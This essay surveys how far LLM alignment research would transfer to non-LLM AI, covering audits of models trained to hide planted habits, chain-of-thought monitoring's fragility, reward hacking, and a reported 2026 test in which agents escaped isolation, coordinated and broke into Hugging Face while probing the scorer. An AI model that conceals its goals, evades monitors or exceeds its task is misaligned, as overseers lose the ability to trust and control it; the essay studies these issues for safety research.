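# How much alignment research would carry over to a different kind of AI

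## Current AI methods and the methods that might replace them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Nearly all of it now concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and other data, then adjust to serve as assistants or carry out tasks on a computer. Suppose a team spends five years learning to understand the inner workings of these models and correct the faults it finds. Then general AI arrives, a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and it is not a language model. The team still has its software, published results, experienced staff and beliefs about how AI systems go wrong. How much of that would help it align the new system?

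Most people in the field do not expect a different kind of AI to replace current methods. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) estimates that over 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a continuous path to superintelligence. This is his impression rather than a survey result, and he disagrees with the majority view. He adds that many of these people concede, when asked directly, that the method might change, but then answer every other question as if it could not.

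A paradigm shift is a change in the basic method by which the most capable AI systems get their abilities. A larger or better-tuned version of the same method does not count as one.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, hold random values. In pretraining they run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it, and the network predicts each token $x_t$ from the ones before it. A procedure called gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss

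$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. Whatever helps prediction lowers the loss, and over enough text that includes grammar, facts, the workings of computer programs and a fair amount of human reasoning. This is imitation learning on an enormous scale.

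A network fresh from pretraining continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers that people wrote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, then shifts the LLM towards outputs that score well. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the usual objective is to maximise

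$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without this penalty, training tends to produce odd outputs that score well but that people dislike.

More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. The computer can then assign the reward without human judgment. Models trained this way learn to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Users can still give it new information in its context (the text it is currently processing), but ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

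### What alignment researchers do with these models

Some alignment research develops ways to train models. RLHF grew out of alignment research, and researchers have since tried to train models to be honest or to follow a written set of principles. Other researchers test the trained models. A black-box evaluation uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The tester sets up a situation in which the model could deceive someone or help with something dangerous, and records what it does.

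Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that a person can make sense of each component. Chain-of-thought monitoring takes less work, since the monitor reads the reasoning that the model writes and looks for bad intentions or errors. Researchers also build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw worth studying, much as biologists breed mice with a disease.

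Some alignment research addresses how to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Amplified oversight uses trusted AI systems to help people supervise them. AI control, a related field, designs safeguards meant to hold even if the supervised model works against them. Older research catalogues failures. In specification gaming, or reward hacking, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system misjudge it. A small group works on theory, studying what a goal or an agent is regardless of how it is built.

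### Possible successors, from the nearest to the farthest

General AI might be built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls this case prosaic AGI and has argued that the field should make it the main target. Some alternatives depart from it much further than others, and a rough measure is how much of the training recipe above each would keep.

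Nearly all alignment research would still apply to a new architecture. Most current LLMs are transformers, which can draw directly on every earlier token as they process each one. State-space models such as Mamba instead carry forward a fixed-size running summary, and several companies have released hybrids. These differences affect efficiency. Byrnes points to a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which transformers and LSTMs, an older design, followed different curves of performance against computing power. But a new architecture is barely a paradigm shift if the data, the objective and the later adjustments stay the same.

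A model might also stop reasoning in readable text. In 2024, researchers at Meta tested a method called Coconut, which feeds the network's last internal state back in as its next input, instead of a token. This is attractive because an internal state holds thousands of numbers and can carry more information than a token, which is one entry from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining could stay much the same, but chain-of-thought monitors would no longer have a written record of the reasoning to read.

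#### Learning that continues during use

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, objects above all to freezing the weights. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he started a company called Oak Lab in July 2026. He thinks the current method needs "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, explained their plan at length in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. On this view, an agent can hold only rough approximations of the world and has to keep adjusting them to whatever part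 of the world it is in.

Updating a whole network on one new example damages what the network already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Javed described how the makers of the code editor Cursor work around this by pooling data from many users and updating their autocomplete model on the whole batch. That works where there are many users, but it does not let one person teach a single copy of the model something specific. Sutton proposes two changes. First, each weight gets its own step size, which limits how far a single example can move it. The system learns these step sizes as it goes, and most end up tiny, which preserves old knowledge. Second, the network keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training sorts the useful ones from the rest. Sutton and Javed hope to have a much better form of continual learning working within a couple of years.

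Javed thinks developers could not simply switch on the new algorithms in an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he does not object to pretraining, and told Sequoia Capital's hosts that developers could do as much of it as they liked. A continual learner could therefore start out close to an LLM and become less like one with use. Assistants that store notes about their users already learn after release in a weak sense, though Sutton does not count this as learning because the weights stay fixed.

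#### Abilities that come from experience instead of imitation

A larger step is to build AI whose abilities don't come from imitating people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted a generation of agents that would become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company dates from November 2025, according to British business records reported by Fortune (2026). Its investors include Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund, and Sequoia, whose partners Huang and Lin sum up the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." In an announcement by NVIDIA, his hardware partner, Silver says researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what humans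 already know. He thinks systems that discover new knowledge for themselves need a very different approach. According to the same announcement, the training may also require new architectures.

AI developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, so the dispute is about what it should build on. In his interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess, which experience can then improve, as it did for the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that the consequences of a move in mathematics can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. He also denied that text prediction supplies any real prior knowledge, since nothing in it defines a right action. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not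 be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers become attached to it. That argument is about how researchers behave, so it doesn't rule out Patel's approach. If Patel is right, the new agents will have an LLM at their core and the five-year team will recognise a lot of what it sees.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, rejects text imitation too but puts something else in its place. In April 2026 he told an audience that the idea of LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His alternative is the world model, a system that takes the current state of the world $s_t$ and an imagined action $a_t$ and predicts the state that would follow:

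$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

An agent with a good $f$ can simulate sequences of actions and carry out the one that best serves its task. LeCun's company AMI Labs proposes to learn such models from cameras and other sensors. Much of that data is unpredictable in its details, so the model predicts an abstract representation that leaves those details out, whereas a generative model would try to predict the raw data. The agent would then plan subject to safety guardrails. Much of this is still deep learning, and the objective is still prediction, so in some respects LeCun's systems would be closer to LLMs than Silver's would be. They would differ from LLMs in what they learn from and how they choose actions. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, also names Fei-Fei Li of World Labs as an advocate of world models, though her version centres on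 what she calls spatial intelligence.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI, his name for a future system that learns and plans by the brain's algorithms, with its goals shaped by a reward function. He argues that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, that its design must fit in a small genome, and that the same design, unmodified, let humans invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. If all this is right, it shows that there is another route to general intelligence, but not that LLMs can't get there. Byrnes believes they can't, but says he doesn't argue for this in the post. He guesses that a human-level brain-like system might train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, and he expects it to be much harder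 to align than an LLM.

These statements are better evidence of what people are attempting than of what will work. Sutton, Silver and LeCun have companies to finance (AMI Labs had raised over a billion dollars by the time of the Brown lecture), and Sequoia and NVIDIA have a commercial interest in Ineffable. Byrnes is the exception, because he hopes the people looking for his new paradigm keep failing until there is a better plan for making it safe.

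#### Systems that are largely not learned

A system whose abilities come mostly from rules, logic and search procedures that people wrote would differ most from today's AI. Few researchers now propose this in pure form. Some instead propose neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning and whose best-known advocate is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Hybrids already exist in mathematics, where a neural network proposes the steps of a proof and a program such as Lean checks them. How much a hybrid differs from an LLM depends on which part provides most of its abilities. An LLM that calls a proof checker, for example, is still an LLM using a tool.

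The main argument against going further comes from Sutton's own essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which draws partly on his years working alongside symbolic AI. Methods that scale with computing power, such as learning and search, have repeatedly overtaken methods that depend on what people already know. Sutton now applies the same argument to LLMs, because they depend on human writing, which is in limited supply.

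### Late arrival and a new method are separate claims

People who think that general AI is a long way off often also think that it will come from something other than LLMs. If LLMs fall short, general AI has to wait for a discovery, and a longer wait gives other methods more time to appear. But either claim could be true without the other. Developers might reach general AI with today's methods after decades of slow and expensive scaling, and the five-year team would then have to update its tools but could still use them on an LLM. Or a new method might arrive next year, too soon for the team to rebuild its tools.

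Byrnes holds something close to the second combination. He thinks that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years" but adds that nobody really knows. He sets a high standard, and his example of what existing AI cannot do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

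LeCun proposes a new method but expects progress to be slow. He said at Brown University in 2026 that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He expects the work to be harder than it looks because it always has been in seventy years of AI. The same year, Sutton called his own goal of a unified, self-correcting mind "within reach" but gave no date. Oak Lab has a rough timeline for part of its target, a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current memory hardware, and he is looking to the hardware of five to ten years from now.

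## What can carry over, and what each technique depends on

After five years the team would have produced problem statements, findings about how models behave, techniques, tools, test sets, and experimental designs. A change of method would affect some of these more than others, even when they come from the same study.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding a fault that a model hides. The researchers made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an LLM with public weights, and trained each copy to have one of 14 bad habits, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from the AI company Anthropic. Half the copies learned their habit from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the habit. The researchers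 then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. The auditor, also an LLM, could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and at the end it submitted ten guesses about the habit. The researchers ran each pairing of model and tool 16 times.

This study addresses the problem of finding a tendency that an AI system won't admit to. The problem would arise for any system whose designers did not write its behaviour by hand, so it should outlast LLMs. The study's design should last nearly as long. To test an auditing tool, researchers plant a known fault in a system, train the system to conceal it, and count how often an auditor finds it without being told. They need a system they can train in this way, but it need not be an LLM. Researchers have already adapted the design once, from a game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective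 in a single model.

The findings seem much less likely to carry over. With chat alone, the auditor identified the habit in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model writes the openings of many texts, and the audited model continues them without the usual chat formatting. Most of the gain came from the models trained on invented documents, where success exceeded 80%. On models that had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The ranking of tools did not hold when the training data changed on the same base model, and there is little reason to expect it to hold when the training method changes.

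The winning technique works because an LLM is first trained to predict documents, so it would not work on a system that never learned to continue text. Another successful tool has the model write the user's next message, so it depends on training on conversations. The 56 test models are all LLMs and would be poor stand-ins for other kinds of AI, but the team could use the auditing software on any system that exchanges text.

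### Reruns, and the separate matter of capability

A team can use a finding as soon as a new system arrives if the finding applies to it unchanged. If the team has to rerun the study, it starts with only a question and a procedure, and must get access to the system, train it and wait for results. That delay could matter a great deal if Byrnes is right that very little research separates a new paradigm's first impressive results from superintelligence.

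People sometimes argue about the first kind of carry-over when the second is easier to defend. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that steps to reduce reward hacking in an LLM also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee wrote that this should make everyone more confident that alignment is solvable. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025), a post on a personal blog, welcomes the result but doubts that it shows that much about AI in general. That doubt is reasonable, but someone who shares it could still give a new system tasks with exploitable scoring and test whether the same link appears.

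Carry-over to a different method is also distinct from carry-over to a stronger system of the same kind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recalls an early finding that larger language models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Anyone who had tested only small models would have been misled about large ones, even though both were the same kind of system. The study of hidden habits trained models not to confess, in order to imitate more capable models that hide their faults well. Under the stronger version of this training, tools that read a model's internal activity did worse on average than chat alone, so they may also do worse on more capable models of the same kind. A technique might move easily to a new architecture and still fail on the next, stronger transformer.

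### What each technique assumes

RLHF depends on what the model could do beforehand. The objective of maximising reward with a penalty for drift has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the probability that the earlier model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave to each answer. An answer with probability zero stays at zero. If a good answer had a probability of one in a million, its reward would have to exceed that of the alternatives by about $13.8\beta$, since $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$, before it became as likely as all of them together. In practice training would probably never find it, because the model has to produce an answer before anyone can reward it.

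RLHF needs a model that already behaves well fairly often, and pretraining on human text supplies one. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers it lucky that LLMs learn human knowledge and values long before they could take over. Some evidence suggests that preference training mostly works with what earlier stages have set. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each stage of training in three open models. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training, the stage researchers had usually blamed. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The result is suggestive at most, because the models were small and their developers used simpler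 methods related to RLHF.

An agent that learns without imitation, as Silver proposes, would have no such starting point. People could still rate its behaviour and train it on the ratings, but the training would have to build good behaviour instead of selecting it from behaviour already learned by imitation.

Sparse autoencoders assume something about internal activity. If $h$ is the vector of activity at some layer of a network, the autoencoder learns directions $d_i$ such that

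$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i,$$

with nearly all the strengths $f_i(h)$ equal to zero at any moment. A person, or an LLM, then looks at the texts that activate a component and guesses what it represents. This fails if no short sum rebuilds $h$ well, or if the components mean nothing to the reader. The directions also belong to one set of weights, so a continual learner would slowly make a finished autoencoder out of date, though the team could train another.

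It is unclear how much would be lost if sparse autoencoders did not carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they gave their auditor little benefit overall. They did help with a model that opposed AI regulation, raising success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because components about AI governance prompted the auditor to ask about the subject. But two tools that used only text succeeded in 15 runs of 16.

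Activation steering assumes that a concept has a stable direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers record the activity on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, take the difference $v$, and replace the activity $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a test on Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data lowered the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model then raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, so the direction had survived the fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changes a network far less than a new training method would. A working direction also isn't always useful. Honesty steering cut the success rate of Sheshadri's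 auditor on the same base model to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

Chain-of-thought monitoring has the most visible weakness. It works only if people can read the model's reasoning and that reasoning affects the answer. If a model can reach the same answer without writing anything, harmless-looking reasoning proves little. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile", and it could disappear even within the current paradigm. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists scaled-up reinforcement learning and latent reasoning, such as Coconut, among the threats. It offers measures of how readable and complete a model's reasoning is, but advises developers not to train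 on them, because a model could learn to score well without remaining monitorable. Training directly on the reasoning carries a similar risk, and outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer does it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has said it does not know whether Google DeepMind intentionally trains on the reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says explicitly that the most advanced AIs must "keep looking like LLMs" for its approach to work. It suggests that if their reasoning becomes unreadable, a second model could be trained to translate it into text, but the translation would then need to be checked.

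Black-box evaluations are useful only if they predict what a system will do outside the test, though they seem to assume almost nothing else about it. Continual learning makes this prediction harder because the system's weights keep changing after the test. An assistant tested on Monday may learn something by Friday that changes its behaviour.

Model organisms depend on researchers being able to train a flaw into a system, and on that flaw resembling one that might arise on its own. The resemblance is already doubtful for LLMs. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant habits may leave traces in a small part of the network, which would make those habits easier to find than natural ones. A new kind of system might also respond differently to the same bad data, because the response may depend on the system's past. Fine-tuning an LLM on insecure code or other narrow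 bad data can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before such fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards.

Honesty training is meant to make a system report truthfully, for example by having it confess at the end of a conversation to anything it did wrong. It works only if the system has some information about its own conduct and can put it into words, and if trainers can check enough of its reports to reward the true ones. LLMs meet the first requirement at least partly. Sheshadri's models often confessed their habits when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A planner that chooses actions with a world model and talks through a separate language module might have no connection between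 its conduct and its reports. Training could then improve the module's answers without revealing what the planner intends.

| Technique | What it assumes | Mildest shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Good behaviour is already common enough to select | Learning from experience without imitation |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few readable components describe internal activity | Learning during use dates a finished autoencoder; dense or unreadable activity defeats the method |
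| Activation steering | A concept has a stable direction that affects behaviour | Learning during use, if it moves the direction |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The system writes readable reasoning and relies on it | Reasoning in internal states; heavier reinforcement learning may be enough |
| Black-box evaluations | Behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use | Learning during use |
| Model organisms | Researchers can train in a realistic flaw | A different training history makes the flaw less realistic; a largely hand-written system prevents the training |
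| Honesty training | The system can report on its own conduct, and trainers can check some reports | A planner whose speech is separate from its decisions |

The last column follows mostly from how the techniques work, not from trials on such systems.

### The case for direct transfer

Tim Hua, who works on LLM alignment, asked in an early 2026 Alignment Forum post whether his work would keep its value if the first AI capable of taking over were not an LLM. He uses "LLM" to mean any system made by roughly the current training recipe, even if its data goes beyond language. His alternatives range from LLMs that gain most of their abilities by updating a store of memories to systems whose parts other AIs adjust directly. He assumes that the new systems are at least as powerful as current LLMs but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train them to do specific things.

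He counts both reusing a test and rerunning an experiment as direct transfer. He says black-box evaluations would work without modification, as would the software for running them, including Petri, an Anthropic program in which one AI probes another's behaviour through long conversations. He thinks researchers could repeat most of the recent alignment studies that don't concern the chain of thought. They could plant a hidden goal in the new system and see who finds it, teach it false facts, or give it tasks with exploitable scoring, perhaps in the same environments built for LLMs. LLM coding assistants might do much of this work. He argues that good research involves choosing good questions as well as answering them, and that those questions would still be worth asking.

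He gives three reasons for expecting sparse decomposition, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, to carry over too. One is that a general AI does not need all its knowledge for any one task, so an interpreter can look at the few active parts and ignore the rest. This is plausible about knowledge, but a sparse autoencoder also works only if the network's activity can be described as a sum of a few directions. A network could use only a little of its knowledge and still spread it across all its units in a form that no such sum captures.

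Hua also argues that sparse descriptions are inherently easier to understand, because a person can follow a few components but not thousands. That is a good reason to look for a sparse description, but it doesn't show that an accurate one exists.

His remaining reason is the natural representation hypothesis, which holds that different AIs represent the world in similar ways. If so, researchers could translate an unfamiliar component into concepts they already know from LLMs. He cites work that translated the internal vectors of one model into those of another without any matched examples. This reason is stronger than the others because it would help researchers work out what components mean, as well as how many are active. Experiments on other architectures can test the hypothesis. It seems most likely to hold for systems that learn from similar data. A planner trained on camera footage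 may represent the world differently from an LLM trained on text.

Even some detailed engineering might carry over. Researchers developed JumpReLU, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, to stop sparse autoencoders from underestimating how strongly components are active. Hua expects that someone decomposing a new system could run into the same problem and use the same fix. He is less confident about activation steering and has no principled reason to expect it to work.

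His case is strongest for problems and experimental designs, where it requires little more than a trainable system. His claim that evaluations run without modification is true of the software. The main difficulty, which he raises himself, is that the new systems might generalise differently, and a personality test that reliably detects sycophancy in LLMs might have no predictive power for them.

### When a test still runs but no longer predicts

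SycEval tests sycophancy by asking a model questions about mathematics and medicine, then objecting to its answers. The objections have four strengths, from a bare "are you sure?" to a claim backed by an invented citation. The harmful result is when the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Suppose the team runs the test on a new agent that learned from experience and converses through text. Suppose also that the software works and the agent abandons 10% of its correct answers, far fewer than the LLMs the team tested before.

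The team couldn't conclude from a low score that the agent won't flatter people. The agent might give little weight to anything users type, in which case it would also ignore a user who was right. Or it might have learned that agreement helps it only over weeks, with the people who control its resources, so it has no reason to flatter a stranger who quizzes it. A high score would be ambiguous too. An agent that treats objections as evidence, in a world where people who object are usually right, would often change its mind without wanting to please anybody.

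An LLM that gives in during the test may do so because of a habit it learned from human text and example answers, and that habit may affect how it responds to real users. If the new agent has no such habit, the score could still measure something consistently, but it would not measure the habit that connects an LLM's test results to its behavior with users.

Even among LLMs, measured sycophancy depends on details of the prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined the wording of SycEval's objections, only some of which name an alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. The researchers also moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question, changing its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, one model then gave way more often, by 19.0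 points, and another less often, by 7.8 points. The paper does not treat the first model's increase as confirmed on its own, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant. If a detail of the template can push two small language models in opposite directions, it could also distort a comparison between LLMs and a new kind of agent.

Different tests of sycophancy can also disagree about whether training made a model more sycophantic. In one of the models that Yang and colleagues followed through training, the SycEval score fell from 65.9% after pretraining to 42.6% in the finished model. The same model's score rose from 41.2% to 74.5% on ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects a user's self-image when it gives advice. A model may also change its answer because it never knew the right one. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026)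 tries to separate this ignorance from sycophancy by comparing models' accuracy in six languages with how often they give way. Sycophantic switching tended to be more common in the languages where a model was more accurate, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone, though six languages is a small sample.

Hua has met the same problem in his own work on LLMs. His project *brief explorations in llm value rankings* ranked each model's values using tens of thousands of questions that each set two values against each other. Compared with 50% for guessing, the rankings predicted the outcomes of held-out questions with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favoured values mostly had no effect on whether the model refused them.

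The team could check whether its sycophancy test still works by training one copy of the new agent to flatter and another not to, then seeing whether the test tells them apart. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a questionnaire distinguished a chatbot set up to be highly sycophantic from one that was not. The team would be using a model organism to recalibrate an evaluation, which requires only an agent that it can train to behave as specified. If the test failed to separate the two copies, the team would know to stop using it. A pass would show only that the test detects flattery the team trained in, which may look different from flattery the agent develops on its own.

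To close that gap, the team would have to compare test scores with how the agent behaves around real people. Researchers have done little of this even for LLMs. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that sycophancy means seeking human approval, yet most tests of it involve no humans. The team can check a flattery test by releasing the agent to a few users and watching what it does. It can't do the same for a test of whether the agent would sabotage its developers, because that test is meant to give an answer before the agent has a real chance to do so.

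## The argument that current work will become obsolete

Tim Hua expects much of the team's work to survive a change of method. A pessimist could let him keep the test software and still think the team had mostly wasted its five years. The pessimist's argument has four premises:

1. General AI will come from methods other than the ones behind LLMs.
2. Researchers have got LLMs to behave well by relying on features peculiar to LLMs.
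3. The new methods will lack those features.
4. Once the new methods start to work, there will be too little time to redo the research.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 24% chance. Steven Byrnes believes something close to all of them and has done the most to defend them.

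### Can LLMs become general AI?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that LLMs were the wrong thing to study. His post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, answered people who saw no sign that LLMs secretly plot against anyone, and nothing in their training that would make them do so. Ruthenis agreed with them about LLMs, but said the older worries about AI concern systems that model the world and search for actions that will achieve their goals, as people do. People can deceive each other and fight bitterly over small differences in values, and a brilliant manipulator can gain power over millions. He argued that a more capable system of the same kind, with values slightly unlike ours, would be dangerous for the same reasons.

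Ruthenis argued that if LLMs don't plot, this is evidence that they aren't general AI, not that general AI will be safe. He compared using LLMs to learn how to align general AI to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win arguments about moral philosophy. He put the burden of proof on those who think LLMs lead to general AI, because they are in effect claiming that researchers have worked out how intelligence works.

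Ruthenis also predicted that LLMs scaled up a thousandfold under the training setup of the time would not develop agency, end the world, or make great scientific discoveries, such as inventing a whole field on their own. He thought that whatever kept LLMs from plotting also kept them from being generally intelligent, so removing one limit would remove the other. He feared that this would happen unnoticed. An engineer who had correctly concluded that LLMs are safe might fix some flaw in the architecture, still think of the result as an LLM, and never check whether the old reasons for calling it safe still applied.

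Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for his work on AI control, raised two objections in the comments. First, he argued that AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to matter, because well-aligned systems with human abilities, running cheaply at a hundred times human speed, could do more alignment research in a year than people have done so far. Second, he argued that an LLM may be too weak to plan within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, while an agent built from it plans very well by writing its reasoning down. If that agent also couldn't hide messages in its text, people could read its plans. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that AI would automate research while its forward passes stayed this weak.

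Ruthenis replied that a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences made no sense to him. Greenblatt pointed out that the agent he had imagined could reason about consequences, but only by writing its reasoning out. Ruthenis conceded that LLMs that reason in text might become general agents, but he had a hunch that this would take too much computing power and that a new architecture would produce them first. He based this partly on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, an early program that tried to turn an LLM into an agent.

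Greenblatt also called the claim of "nearly no data" overstated. He would have accepted that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but he thought researchers could learn a lot from current AIs, perhaps through careful experiments with model organisms. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been accurate, and that current training shows something about how reinforcement and gradient descent shape a system. This is a significant concession, because much of the research in the previous section is about how training shapes a system. He still held that nobody should assume the limits of LLMs' thinking will apply to general AI.

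Byrnes makes the stronger claim that LLMs cannot become superintelligent, whatever data, reinforcement learning or extra software developers add, but he gives less argument for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he does defend the possibility of a much better method against the usual objection that somebody would have found it by now. He admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to make, but points out that some ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, arrived years after they could have. As a fallback, he argues in the companion post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), that if LLMs do become general AI, they will probably invent the more dangerous kind themselves.

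### What the events of 2026 did to these predictions

In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A year earlier, the models that reached gold-medal standard had all failed the hardest problem. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified.

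The same month, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

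This counts against Ruthenis's prediction that LLMs would not develop agency. He had allowed for people misusing half-autonomous agents, but here the agents went beyond their task without anyone directing them to. He could answer that the training setup had changed, because developers had since added large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but he would still have to give up his conclusion, because developers got from the LLMs he considered harmless to these agents by adding to the existing training method, and alignment researchers can study the result with tools they already have. If LLM agents now do some of what the older worries describe, they provide relevant data.

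His hunch about computing power also looks wrong, since agents that reason in text have gone far beyond AutoGPT and no new architecture has overtaken them. His prediction about discoveries fares better, because settling an open question is a scientific discovery but doesn't amount to inventing a field. His warning that capability and danger would increase together fits the events well. The attack doesn't show that an LLM can plot silently within a forward pass, since the agents coordinated in writing.

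Two later forecasts that LLMs would fall short have had mixed results. In *A Bear Case*, from early 2025, Ruthenis expected that no known line of progress would lead to general AI, and that further gains would have less and less to do with models seeming smarter overall. He wasn't fully committed to this view and was waiting to see what agents and longer reasoning would bring. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicted that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns, and that there would be no general AI in 2026 or 2027. The mathematics results count against steeply diminishing returns in that field, but they may not extend to most other work, because computers can't check it the way they can check a proof.

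80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which its host Rob Wiblin recorded before the Hugging Face attack, emphasises the gap between clean and messy work. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having models run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggled with complex real-world tasks like these. Wiblin counts the nature of the gap among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI.

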